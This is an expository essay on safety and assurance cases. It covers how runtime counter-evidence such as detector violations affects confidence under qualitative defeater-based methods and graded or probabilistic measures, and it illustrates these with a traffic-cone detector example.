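# Runtime counter-evidence in safety cases: what qualitative and quantitative measures of confidence can express

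## Safety cases and the evidence that arrives after deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators in Canada and the United Kingdom require one for nuclear plants, British law requires one for offshore oil platforms, and developers of automated vehicles increasingly write them too. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and other qualities. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) traces the modern form to a series of major accidents, including the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people.

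Engineers have traditionally finished the safety case before the system enters service, but evidence keeps arriving afterwards, and some of it counts against their argument. How far that evidence should change confidence in the argument depends partly on how people express confidence. Some methods only let them accept or reject a claim, while others use probabilities or related scales, so confidence can change by degrees.

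### Claims, reasoning steps and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that may be true or false, which is why *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) treats claims as logical propositions. The top claim in a safety case is usually too broad to test directly, so it is divided into narrower ones. In an example from Koopman (2021), a specialist in automated vehicle safety, the claim "System avoids pedestrians" rests on three others: the system detects pedestrians, it manoeuvres around those it has detected, and it stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Tests, analyses and simulations provide evidence for the narrower claims. The inference from these to the broad claim needs its own justification, because the three together establish that the system avoids pedestrians only if there is no other way for it to hit one.

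Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly introduced in the 1990s, represents a safety argument as a diagram. Rectangles, called goals, state the claims; parallelograms, called strategies, hold the reasoning steps; and circles, called solutions, point to the evidence. Arrows run down from each claim to whatever supports it, and notes at the side record context and assumptions. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give a small example for a machine-learning component that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. One goal in their diagram concerns the model's performance, and the evidence for it is a recall of 95.66 per cent. Recall is the share of the cones present that the detector found. In testing, it found 2,334 and missed 106.

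Such a diagram shows a safety case's conclusion and the grounds for it. It does not show confidence, which is how strongly those grounds justify the conclusion. Two safety cases can have the same top claim and the same structure even though one rests on thousands of tests and the other on a dozen. Bloomfield and Rushby first ask whether an argument is sound and then how much confidence it deserves. They illustrate weak support with a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test has passed. Suppose engineers validated the oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. The oracle may well be sound, but for the changed requirements, the old validation would have had the same result even if it were not, so it gives no reason to believe the oracle is sound for them.

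The people who prepare a safety case can also be confident that the system is safe before they have examined the argument. Diemert gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006 although it had a safety case. The official inquiry blamed "a widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was 'safe anyway'", which rested on thirty years of successful flying.

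Confidence in a claim is different from any number the claim contains. The claim "the detector fails in fewer than one frame in ten" includes a failure rate, which is a property of the detector. Confidence describes how well the available evidence supports the whole claim, so an engineer can be very confident that a detector fails often.

### Why the argument needs revisiting

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) observe in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that safety cases typically certify a system at design time, and that systems then change in operation. They describe a traditional view in which engineers should not update the argument often, and having to update it after the system has run means it was invalid to begin with. This view is reasonable for a machine whose design and surroundings don't change, but it fits badly with a component that learned its behaviour from a finite set of images.

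Herd and Heinemann list several ways in which a safety argument can stop being valid. The data can shift, as when a cone detector trained and tested on one kind of road is used on another and its test results no longer describe how it will perform. New requirements or new technology can also invalidate assumptions about the rest of the system. Slides by Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, list what a safety argument typically depends on, including the design, the configuration, the operating environment, the known hazards, the belief that the list of hazards is sufficient and the estimated effect of each safeguard. Habli notes that every item can change and often does. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case forces others throughout the document.

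*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes practical drift, a gradual loss of safety margin that goes unnoticed because nothing bad happens. Its example is an aircraft that taxis itself, using a neural network to estimate its position relative to the runway's centreline. On a dry day with good visibility, operators might tolerate larger deviations from the centreline to clear the runway sooner. The aircraft would then enter states that the safety case had prohibited. As long as performance improves and nobody is harmed, people do not see those states as violations, even though the risk is rising.

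### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed keeping the safety argument up to date with the system for as long as the system operates. Habli describes the proposal as a cycle of four activities. Engineers identify where the case is uncertain and which measurable quantities bear on that uncertainty. They monitor those quantities, analyse the data to update their confidence in the relevant claims, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

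Two of Habli's sample rules show that the way confidence is expressed affects which rules a computer can apply. One removes a branch of the argument when traffic density exceeds the limit that the branch assumed. A computer can apply this rule knowing only whether an assumption is true or false. The other creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a set level. It works only if confidence comes in degrees and someone has chosen a way to calculate it. Habli's slides suggest Bayesian reasoning for this calculation, marked with a question mark.

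Denney and Pai later wrote that this kind of monitoring can show which parts of an argument may have failed, but leaves implicit how much the actual risk has changed. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a 2025 paper on robots that work alongside people, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues report that practical applications are still scarce.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for products that operate without human intervention, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to define what should be monitored. The standard defines an SPI loosely, as any performance metric that relates specifically to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) tightens this definition by requiring an SPI to combine a measured quantity with a threshold and to bear on a particular claim in the safety case. A smooth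 ride around corners is desirable, but it is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. A bare figure, such as one per cent of objects missed by a camera, is not an SPI either, because whether one per cent is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives.

A measurement that breaches the threshold is a violation. In Koopman and Kane's scheme, a violation means that the claim is false and someone should repair the argument. But they add that a single incident may not be a violation. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a vehicle's incident may be the one allowed or one of too many, and only the history of the whole fleet can distinguish the two. Denney and Pai account for this in their definition by requiring every indicator to state its exposure, the amount of operation the count covers. For the taxiing aircraft, one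 indicator allows at most one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations.

Indicators can also be lagging or leading. A lagging indicator, such as a count of collisions, changes only after harm has occurred, while a leading indicator changes beforehand. Diemert's example of a leading indicator is the number of near misses, and Koopman and Kane's is the number of pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) recommends attaching indicators to detailed sub-claims, so that violations show up before a dangerous event occurs. Early warning requires an extra inference, because a pedestrian missed by one sensor matters only to the extent that the other sensors miss the same pedestrian, whereas a collision bears directly on whether the vehicle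 is safe.

### Three kinds of defeater

Engineers can record a doubt inside the argument as a defeater, which is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. Diemert, following earlier work by John Goodenough and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of defeater by their target. All three can apply to the argument that the cone detector finds cones reliably enough, which uses the detector's test recall as evidence.

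A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim itself. Footage from the road might show the detector missing most of the cones at one site after another. An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence: somebody discovers that the people who labelled the test images overlooked many of the cones, so the recall figure is wrong. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The recall figure might be perfectly accurate and yet come entirely from daylight images, in which case it does little to show that the detector works at night. (Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" more broadly, for any case in which the evidence is inadequate to justify the confidence required.)

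Only the rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the detector is bad. With faulty labels or daylight images, the detector may be excellent, but the engineers have lost their grounds for believing so. Herd and Heinemann object that a defeater in a purely qualitative argument either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, and so cannot express finer differences.

### What a method may need to express

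Whether that objection matters depends on what engineers need to record. Observations of a running system can put them in at least six different positions with respect to a claim:

1. *The claim is false.* Records from the whole fleet show the cone detector failing far more often than the claim allows.
2. *The claim is less likely than before.* A bad frame turns up in an otherwise clean stretch of driving.
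3. *The claim is more likely than before.* The detector passes many more construction sites, in varied weather, without a bad frame.
4. *The support for the claim has lapsed, though nothing contradicts it.* The manufacturer fits a different camera, and the old test results now describe equipment that is no longer on the road.
5. *The sources conflict.* The vehicle's own monitor reports clean frames, while a person reviewing the same drive finds missed cones.
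6. *The evidence is stale.* The fleet has not passed a construction site for a year. No particular event has broken the link between the old observations and the present, but they are a weaker guide than they were.

Here, a method's expressiveness is its ability to distinguish these six positions. The distinctions matter because they call for different responses. A false claim may be a reason to take vehicles off the road, while lapsed support is a reason to repeat the tests with the new camera. When sources conflict, someone has to find out which is wrong, and when evidence is stale, more driving is needed to replace it. If a method gives the same output in all four situations, the engineer has to use some other source to tell them apart.

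### The two-window log

A small example shows where the methods differ. Its numbers are invented, but its set-up follows Herd and Heinemann's simulated cone detector. For each camera frame, their monitor counts the cones within a set distance and calculates the share the detector missed. A frame is a violation if that share is half or more, and clean otherwise. The monitor then assesses the frames in non-overlapping windows of ten. Because the road is simulated, the monitor has the true position of every cone. On a real road, those positions would have to come from another source, such as people labelling the recordings.

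The claim is that *the detector violates its threshold in fewer than one frame in ten*. This refers to the long-run rate in the conditions the safety case was written for, not the count in any particular window. The log follows.

| Stage | Clean frames | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 18 | 0 |
| First window in operation | 10 | 0 |
| Second window in operation | 9 | 1 |

For simplicity, the example assumes that every frame in the log contains at least one cone and that the frames are independent. Without the first assumption, an empty road would produce favourable evidence, because Herd and Heinemann's procedure counts a frame with no cones as clean. The second assumption often fails for real camera frames taken a fraction of a second apart, since a lorry that hides the cones in one frame will probably hide them in the next.

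The example contains two thresholds. Missing half the cones makes a frame a violation, and the claim allows at most one frame in ten to be this bad. The bad frame in the second window is a violation, but the claim could still be true because it tolerates occasional violations.

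## Defeaters, which refute a claim or leave it unchanged

When a test exposes a software bug, engineers look for the cause and repair it, usually without asking how many other tests passed. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat a confirmed defeater the same way. The safety case is then unsound and the system may be unsafe, so someone has to change one or both.

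There is a mathematical reason not to let good results offset a failure. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses a formula by Strigini and Povyakalo for the probability that a piece of software survives *n* flights without failing:

P(survival) = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Here *q* is the probability that the software has no faults, and *f* is the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that the software has no faults, and that a fault would cause a failure in one flight in 100 million. The probability of completing 100 million flights without a failure is then about 94 per cent. If the software fails once, it must contain a fault, so *q* drops to zero and the probability of completing the next 100 million flights without a failure drops to about 37 per cent. Only a repair can raise *q* again, however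 many clean flights came before the failure.

This argument assumes that fault-free software is possible. A cone detector trained on images will always miss some cones, and the claim in the two-window log allows for some misses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that they are mainly concerned with conventional systems such as flight controls and nuclear power plants. For a learned component, the case for investigating every violation is more modest. One bad frame may have a cause, such as low sun, that will recur at other sites, and a count of violations does not identify that cause.

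### Indefeasible justification

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing assurance cases. Its goal is *indefeasible* justification, which means that people who accept the case are confident that no remaining doubt would change their decision.

Rushby took this criterion from epistemology, the study of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Bertrand Russell described a problem case for this definition. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that this is the time. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows the time. One remedy is to require that a justified belief have no defeaters. A defeater is a further claim that would remove the justification if the person came to believe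 it. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief.

Nobody can check a belief against every fact, so Rushby asks only that the engineers be unable to imagine new information that would make them retract the case. Once they reach that point, they can stop working on it.

Engineers cannot list dangers they have never thought of. Rushby therefore holds that if an argument shows that the system handles every hazard on a list, it must also include the claim that the list is complete, supported by evidence about how carefully the analysts compiled it. Reviewers can then challenge that claim directly, but a fleet on real roads may still meet a hazard that careful analysts missed.

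Rushby also considers the worry that reviewers will raise endless trivial doubts. He replies that a nearly finished case already contains answers to the credible objections, so engineers can dismiss most new ones quickly.

### True, unsupported and false

Bloomfield and colleagues set out rules that give each claim in an argument one of three values: true, unsupported or false. The values spread upward from the bottom of the argument. An assumption the engineers have justified counts as true, and a claim with nothing beneath it counts as unsupported.

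Evidence enters the argument in two steps. The first claim describes a measurement, such as "the detector found 95.66 per cent of the cones in the test images", and it counts as true if the evidence is present. The second claim says what the measurement means, such as "the detector finds cones reliably enough", and people judge how well the evidence supports it. The second claim counts as true if the support is strong, unsupported if the support is weak, and false if there is strong evidence against it.

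Higher in the argument, a claim is true only if all its subclaims are true, along with any extra claim needed to justify the reasoning step. Otherwise it is unsupported.

Anyone reviewing the case can attach a doubt to any part of it. For example, an engineer might suspect that all the test images show daylight scenes and record this against the step from test results to reliability. Even before anyone investigates the doubt, the reliability claim and every claim above it immediately become unsupported, which leaves the whole case open.

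If the engineers investigate and find that the images do all show daylight, they have *sustained* the defeater. This is an undercutting defeater, so the reliability claim stays unsupported but does not become false. The engineers now have to change something, perhaps by testing at night or restricting the system to daytime use.

If the suspicion is mistaken, they can *refute* it with a second defeater aimed at the first. They might find, for example, that the archive holds a separate set of night images on which the detector also passed. The first defeater then counts as false, and the reliability claim returns to its earlier value. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the second defeater must bring in a new consideration, because merely denying the first only restates the original claim.

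The engineers can also accept a doubt as a residual doubt. For example, they might decide that driving past a construction site during a solar eclipse is too rare to matter. They must justify this in writing, considering how likely the problem is and how bad it would be. Under the rules, the doubt then counts as false, so the claim it targets remains true.

An *exact* defeater, by contrast, directly negates its target claim. If the engineers sustain "the detector does not find cones reliably enough", the original claim becomes false. Exact defeaters let engineers argue by elimination, where they try to show that a system is safe by refuting each reason to think it unsafe.

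"Unsupported" can mean either that nobody has finished investigating a doubt or that somebody has investigated it and found it to be right. An engineer has to look at the defeater's value to tell which.

### Why "false" does not travel upward

A safety case might argue that a vehicle slows down for construction sites because its detector finds cones reliably and its planning software responds correctly. If the detector is unreliable, the vehicle may still slow down, because a map might show the site or another sensor might pick out the barriers. Concluding that the vehicle fails to slow down would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A then not B" from "if A then B". Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat the higher claim as unsupported, rather than false, when a subclaim is false.

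However, when the subclaims are equivalent to the claim above them, a false subclaim does make that claim false. Their software can't detect these cases because it doesn't interpret the wording of claims, so they tell engineers to use an exact defeater instead.

The wording of the top claim determines how much the difference between "unsupported" and "false" matters there. If the claim reads "the system is safe", "unsupported" leaves open whether the system is safe. If it reads "the argument establishes that the system is safe", Bloomfield and colleagues note that "unsupported" amounts to "false". An operator who may run a system only with a valid safety case has a problem under either wording.

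### Challenges in Goal Structuring Notation

GSN shows doubts with a dotted arrow from a challenge, which may be a claim or a piece of counter-evidence, to the part of the argument it attacks. If the challenge proves valid, that part is defeated and engineers mark it with a cross.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GSN treats an element as either true or refuted, with no third value for a claim that has lost its support. But an engineer using GSN can challenge the link between two elements as well as the elements themselves. Crossing out the link between the daylight test results and the reliability claim would show that the results no longer support the claim, without declaring the claim false. According to the GSN standard, experts decide what a defeat means for the rest of the argument, and will probably restructure it.

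### Writing the defeaters before deployment

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use GSN challenges to decide what to monitor. Before the system enters service, engineers go through the safety case and ask what could happen in operation to undermine each part. The result is an *operational dialectic argument*, a set of hypothetical challenges together with the evidence that would make each one real. For each challenge, the engineers choose something to monitor and a trigger. These are some of the examples for a self-driving vehicle:

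| Possible challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than it did in testing | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | More than 10 per cent above the rate in testing |
| Driving conditions differ from those expected | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test images |
| The vehicle no longer matches the test platform | Changes to sensors, processors and other parts | Notice of any modification |
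| The camera needs recalibrating | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |

The last two triggers can fire even if the vehicle has driven perfectly. They detect lapsed support and stale evidence, which a count of violations would miss.

A trigger leads to an investigation, whose result is not known in advance. In the first example, the detector had exceeded the safety requirement in testing by enough that a rate 10 per cent worse still satisfies it. The investigators might find that the roads differ from those expected, that another component is performing poorly, or that the engineers chose the wrong trigger. If they can explain why the system is still acceptably safe, they record the explanation as a rebuttal. Otherwise the operator must act, for instance by lowering the speed limit or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

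Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest that the absence of significant incidents might help to justify a rebuttal, which lets good results influence the assessment again at this stage. That may be reasonable when other sensors have demonstrably compensated for the detector's failures. Relying on the absence of incidents alone, though, resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", and the method has no rule for how much a clean record should count.

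### When every violation refutes a claim

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, adopt a stricter rule. A violation makes the claim false, as in Koopman and Kane's scheme, but an indicator that stays within its threshold does not prove the claim true, because no indicator catches every way in which a claim can fail.

On this view, each violation reveals a latent defect in the safety case, and engineers must find its root cause. Claims low in the argument may fail fairly often, but safety margins and backup mechanisms usually prevent harm. The response ranges from slower driving to grounding the fleet, depending on how much the risk has risen. Ratiu and colleagues therefore apply degrees to the risk and the response, but not to the claim itself, which is simply violated.

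They also propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One detects a loss that occurred without any warning from lower in the argument, which suggests that the existing indicators are inadequate. Another detects when an indicator is violated again before engineers have finished analysing the previous violations. The safety team is then saturated and must take immediate precautions. Requiring engineers to find the root cause of every violation therefore works only if violations are rare enough for them to keep up.

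### How strongly evidence supports a claim

Rushby distinguishes two ways in which evidence can fall short. In "noetic" defeat, something wrong or missing removes the whole basis for the evidence, as when engineers tested a different version of the software. In "graduated" defeat, the evidence is limited, since a longer test might always have found another problem. Engineers must eliminate noetic defeaters, but they can manage graduated ones by gathering enough evidence.

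To judge whether evidence is strong enough, Assurance 2.0 uses *confirmation measures*. One comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked on it with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

This measure compares the probability of the evidence E if the claim C is true with its probability if C is false. A positive result supports the claim, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the evidence is equally likely either way. The old test-oracle validation described earlier would score about zero for the changed requirements.

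In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) don't rely only on the probability of the claim given the evidence, because it may be high when people already believed the claim and the evidence has contributed little. Good's measure can also be written as the logarithm of the ratio of the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence to the odds before. If an expert's confidence in the claim rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the odds rise from 1 to 9 and the measure is about 0.95, using base-ten logarithms.

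The same measure can show how a violation in the two-window log counts against the claim. Suppose a good detector violates its threshold in 5 per cent of frames and a bad one in 20 per cent. A clean frame scores log(0.95/0.80), or about +0.07, and a violation scores log(0.05/0.20), or about −0.60, so one violation cancels roughly eight clean frames.

Confirmation measures can therefore express degrees of counter-evidence, but the three-valued rules use them only to decide whether a claim at the bottom of the argument is true, unsupported or false. Two claims that pass the test are treated as equally true, even if one passed easily and the other only just. Bloomfield and Rushby expect engineers to use the ideas behind the measures informally, with numerical experiments to sharpen their judgement, rather than decide mechanically from a number.

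### Whether the effect is really binary

Herd and Heinemann object that defeaters either refute a claim or leave it unchanged, and they extend this objection to safety performance indicators in qualitative arguments. They add that good performance counts in such arguments only indirectly, when experts periodically review the system.

Their description fits the pattern of Ratiu and colleagues and GSN's two values, but it is not quite right for Assurance 2.0, where a sustained defeater usually makes a claim unsupported without refuting it. This third value is useful because it separates a false claim from one whose support has lapsed. Conflicting sources and stale evidence can also make a claim unsupported, and engineers may be able to tell from the defeater's text which problem they face.

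The underlying objection still applies, because these values don't come in degrees. A claim with one open doubt has the same value as a claim with twenty. A residual doubt doesn't change the value, since the rules treat the doubt as false. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that logical soundness "lacks graduation" and add a separate numerical assessment for comparing the strength of arguments. Other methods remain qualitative but add grades, for instance by attaching a strength of knowledge to each verdict or by counting the doubts that engineers have eliminated.

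Engineers can also describe the seriousness of a doubt in words, but this depends on good records. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers handle defeaters in ad hoc ways and document them poorly. They propose a standard card for recording a defeater's severity and likelihood, any remaining risk, and the events that should prompt another review of it. So far they have tried the card in two case studies.

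Clean operation has no effect on a claim that is already true, because the rules have no value higher than true. It can still help to refute a doubt. If engineers suspect that the detector fails at night, a large body of carefully checked night driving could persuade them that it doesn't. The claim would then go from unsupported to true, which could change the verdict on the entire case. A person has to decide that the driving was sufficient, so Herd and Heinemann are right that clean operation enters through review.

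### The two-window log

Assume that the engineers accepted the claim before deployment on the strength of the 18 clean frames. No defeater-based rule changes the verdict after the first window. After the second, with its single violation, the result depends on the rule they chose:

| Rule | After the first window | After the second window |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in a window refutes the claim | No change | Refuted |
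| Two violations in a window refute the claim | No change | No change |
| Violations in a tenth of all operational frames refute the claim | No change | No change |
| A rate more than 10 per cent above the test rate raises a challenge | No change | Challenged, pending investigation |
| An engineer records any violation as a doubt | No change | Unsupported, pending investigation |

The fourth rule uses the trigger from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, which is set 10 per cent above the level of violations seen in testing. The detector had no violations in testing, so the threshold is zero and any violation activates the rule.

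Assurance 2.0's rules for evidence give no single answer either. With the illustrative rates of 5 and 20 per cent, the bad frame alone scores −0.60, which counts against the claim. The second window as a whole scores about +0.07, close to neutral, and would leave the claim unsupported if it were the only evidence. All 38 frames together score about +2.16, so the claim would probably remain true. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a test campaign counts as evidence and a single test does not, which favours assessing the frames together. But good results can then offset a violation within the body of evidence before any defeater is considered.

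The first rule in the table is too strict for this claim, which allows violations in up to one frame in ten, although the rule seems a natural way to apply the principle that every violation refutes its claim. A detector with a long-run violation rate of 5 per cent satisfies the claim, yet about 40 per cent of its windows would contain at least one violation. Requiring two violations reduces these false alarms to about 9 per cent of windows. However, a detector that violates its threshold in one frame in five would then go undetected in about 38 per cent of windows.

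No finite window can strictly contradict a claim about a long-run rate, so refuting such a claim always requires a statistical judgement. With defeaters, engineers make that judgement in advance, when they set the threshold, which makes it harder for an operator to explain away an unwelcome result later. The drawback is that the verdict does not show how far the result lies from the threshold. Under the first rule, a window with one violation and a window with ten both simply refute the claim.

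## Graded judgements without probabilities

An engineer can often rank the support for two claims without being able to say how probable either one is. A cone detector that has passed tests at fifty construction sites has better support than one that has passed at two, but this comparison does not yield a figure such as 0.93. An engineer who has to enter a figure on a form will supply one anyway. In *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* (2022), Yassir Idmessaoud, Didier Dubois and Jérémie Guiochet call such numbers a "naive encoding" of originally qualitative judgements.

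Some methods grade confidence with counts, ranks or words instead of probabilities. They can record that a violation has weakened a claim without refuting it. They handle repeated violations less well, because a ranking doesn't specify how many weak pieces of evidence amount to a strong one.

### Defeaters that only weaken a claim

The philosopher John Pollock introduced the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters in the early 1970s. He later held that defeat was all or nothing, so a defeater weaker than the argument it attacked had no effect. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) abandons this view.

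Suppose the support for a claim has a strength of 5. On the old view, a defeater of strength 4.9 leaves the claim untouched, while one of strength 5 removes its justification completely. Pollock came to think it unreasonable that a defeater only slightly weaker than the support should do no damage. The new rule subtracts one from the other:

justification = *x* − *y* if *y* is less than *x*, and 0 otherwise

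Here *x* is the strength of the support and *y* the strength of the defeater, so the defeater of strength 4.9 leaves a justification of only 0.1. The result never drops below zero, because having no justification for a claim is different from having a reason to think it false. Pollock's later theory therefore avoids Herd and Heinemann's complaint that a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged.

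Pollock also argues for the change with two lotteries. In the first, ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and nine other tickets each have about a one-in-nine chance. In the second, ticket 1 has the same chance, but there are many more other tickets, each with only 11 chances in a million. In both lotteries, there is a strong reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose, but also an argument that it will win, because some ticket must win and each of the others will probably lose. This counterargument is much stronger in the second lottery, so Pollock concludes that the belief that ticket 1 will lose is less justified there. Anyone who equates confidence with probability will disagree, because ticket 1 has the same chance of losing in both. The simpler point about nearly equal strengths is more convincing.

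Subtraction makes sense only on a scale with equal steps, which a ranking does not provide. Pollock obtains such a scale by finding the probability *r* at which a purely statistical reason would balance the reason in question. The reason's strength is then log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), the logarithm of the odds. With base-ten logarithms, a reason with *r* = 0.9 has a strength of about 0.95, and one with *r* = 0.99 has a strength of about 2.

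Pollock uses probabilities to measure the strength of individual reasons, but treats an argument as being as strong as its weakest premise or step. Multiplying the probabilities would give a much lower result for a long argument. If 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is only 0.37. Pollock replies that an engineer building a bridge will happily use 100 measurements to calculate the size of a girder. But a safety engineer may need the combined probability, because at least one of the 100 claims is probably false, and a vehicle may be safe only if all of them are true.

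Pollock also denies that separate reasons for a claim add up, and counts only the strongest. Pollock's example of two witnesses suggests that a second clean window can still add support. When two people report the same event, their agreement forms a single new reason, and its strength depends on how often such pairs of reports are true. Agreement makes the report more credible if the witnesses are independent, but less credible if they back each other up only when they are lying. By the same reasoning, twenty clean frames form one reason, which is stronger if they come from twenty sites than if they come from the same second of driving.

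An undercutting defeater and a rebutting defeater can together remove a justification that neither could remove alone. Suppose the support for the cone detector's reliability has a strength of 5. An engineer has an undercutting defeater of strength 3, a reason to think that the test images do not represent real roads, and a rebutting defeater of strength 3, a reason to think that the detector misses too many cones. Pollock subtracts both, and no justification remains. Two undercutting defeaters of strength 3 would leave a justification of 2, because he subtracts only the strongest undercutting defeater.

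The theory can also handle stale evidence. An observation gives a reason to believe that what was observed is still true, and Pollock lets this reason weaken over time. A claim about construction sites could therefore gradually lose justification during a year in which the fleet visited none.

### Counting eliminated doubts

Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, propose eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and try to eliminate them one by one. The method measures confidence as *i* out of *n*, where *n* is the number of doubts identified and *i* the number eliminated, rather than by the strength of reasons. This measure is called a Baconian probability, a term from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen that refers to Francis Bacon's method of ruling out rival explanations.

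Resolving four out of five doubts does not give a claim a probability of 0.8, because the count ignores how serious each doubt is. Suppose the remaining doubt is that the detector fails at night, which would make the claim false, and that nothing else could make it false. The count is four out of five whether this doubt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, which gives the claim a probability of 99 per cent, or a 90 per cent chance, which gives it a probability of 10 per cent.

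The count also depends on how engineers word their list. If they split the doubt about night driving into one about lit roads and another about unlit roads, four out of five becomes four out of six, although nobody has learned anything. A probability of 0.8 for a claim implies a probability of 0.2 that it is false, whereas an uneliminated doubt may be one that nobody has investigated. Zero out of five therefore means that the engineers have not yet built up any support, and the detector could still be excellent.

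Patrick Graydon of NASA examined these counts in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) and pointed out that Baconian probabilities were originally ranks, which do not support arithmetic, yet some proposals for safety cases perform arithmetic on them. Software makes such arithmetic easy. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, a web page by the German research institute fortiss, shows a tool that labels a goal 15/29 because engineers have ruled out 15 of its 29 defeaters. It also computes belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the defeaters. The label is acceptable as a record of progress, but using it as a proportion would require assuming that all 29 defeaters matter equally.

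Counts work best for tracking one list over time. If engineers eliminate the last of five doubts without changing the list, their confidence should rise. If they then discover a sixth, the count goes from five out of five to five out of six, which correctly shows that they have more work to do. Clean operation affects the count only if it eliminates a doubt, so the thousandth clean frame usually makes no difference.

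### Requiring strong knowledge

A count also leaves out how well the engineers know that they have eliminated each doubt. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, make the strength of that knowledge their measure of confidence. They observe that a probability does not reveal how anyone arrived at it, and that combining probabilities in a calculation does not preserve this information. In their method, a claim is true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict, and otherwise it is uncertain. Knowledge is strong if it meets four criteria:

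- **Direction:** The evidence consistently points one way, and there is enough representative evidence to make the conclusion reliable. The engineers have also looked for counter-evidence and included it.
- **Interpretation:** The meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and the engineers have looked for biases and hidden assumptions.
- **Source:** The evidence comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or such a party has verified it.
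- **Method:** The people who gathered the evidence applied recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have approved any new methods.

Engineers who lack strong knowledge about a claim may still treat it as an assumption if they can control it, meaning that they can either enforce it or detect when it stops being true and respond. A good runtime monitor might therefore justify an assumption that test results alone could not.

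Values pass up the argument by a simple rule. If *A* is the combined value of the subclaims and *B* is the justification for inferring the conclusion from them, then:

conclusion = *A* if *B* is true, and uncertain otherwise

Hafver and colleagues illustrate this with software that finds cracks in photographs. They want to show that it detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Their evidence is that the software and the experts found cracks at similar rates in the same test images. This supports the conclusion only if experts do as well with images as in person. Nobody knows whether that is true, so the conclusion is uncertain however well the software did on the test.

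Unlike the rules of Assurance 2.0, the rule also passes "false" from subclaims to the conclusion. This is correct only if the justification shows that the conclusion is true if and only if its subclaims are true.

Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their rule into a formula for probabilities, with 0.5 standing for complete ignorance:

P(*C*) = P(*A*)P(*B*) + 0.5(1 − P(*B*))

If the subclaims have a probability of 0.9 and the justification 0.6, the formula gives the conclusion a probability of 0.74. They advise against using it because this figure suggests more precision than the underlying knowledge supports.

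Without it, though, their method recognises only one boundary, between strong knowledge and everything else. A claim that narrowly fails one criterion gets the same value as a claim with no evidence. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument that still contains uncertainties. An engineer can recover some detail by recording which criterion failed. For example, a claim whose sources conflict would fail the criterion of direction. The method has not yet been applied to a real safety case.

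### Ordered grades and repeated evidence

Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, propose a scale with more grades. They present a numerical method based on Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates belief, disbelief and ignorance, and an alternative that replaces the numbers with *qualitative capacities*. These require only an ordered scale, such as none, weak, moderate, strong and complete.

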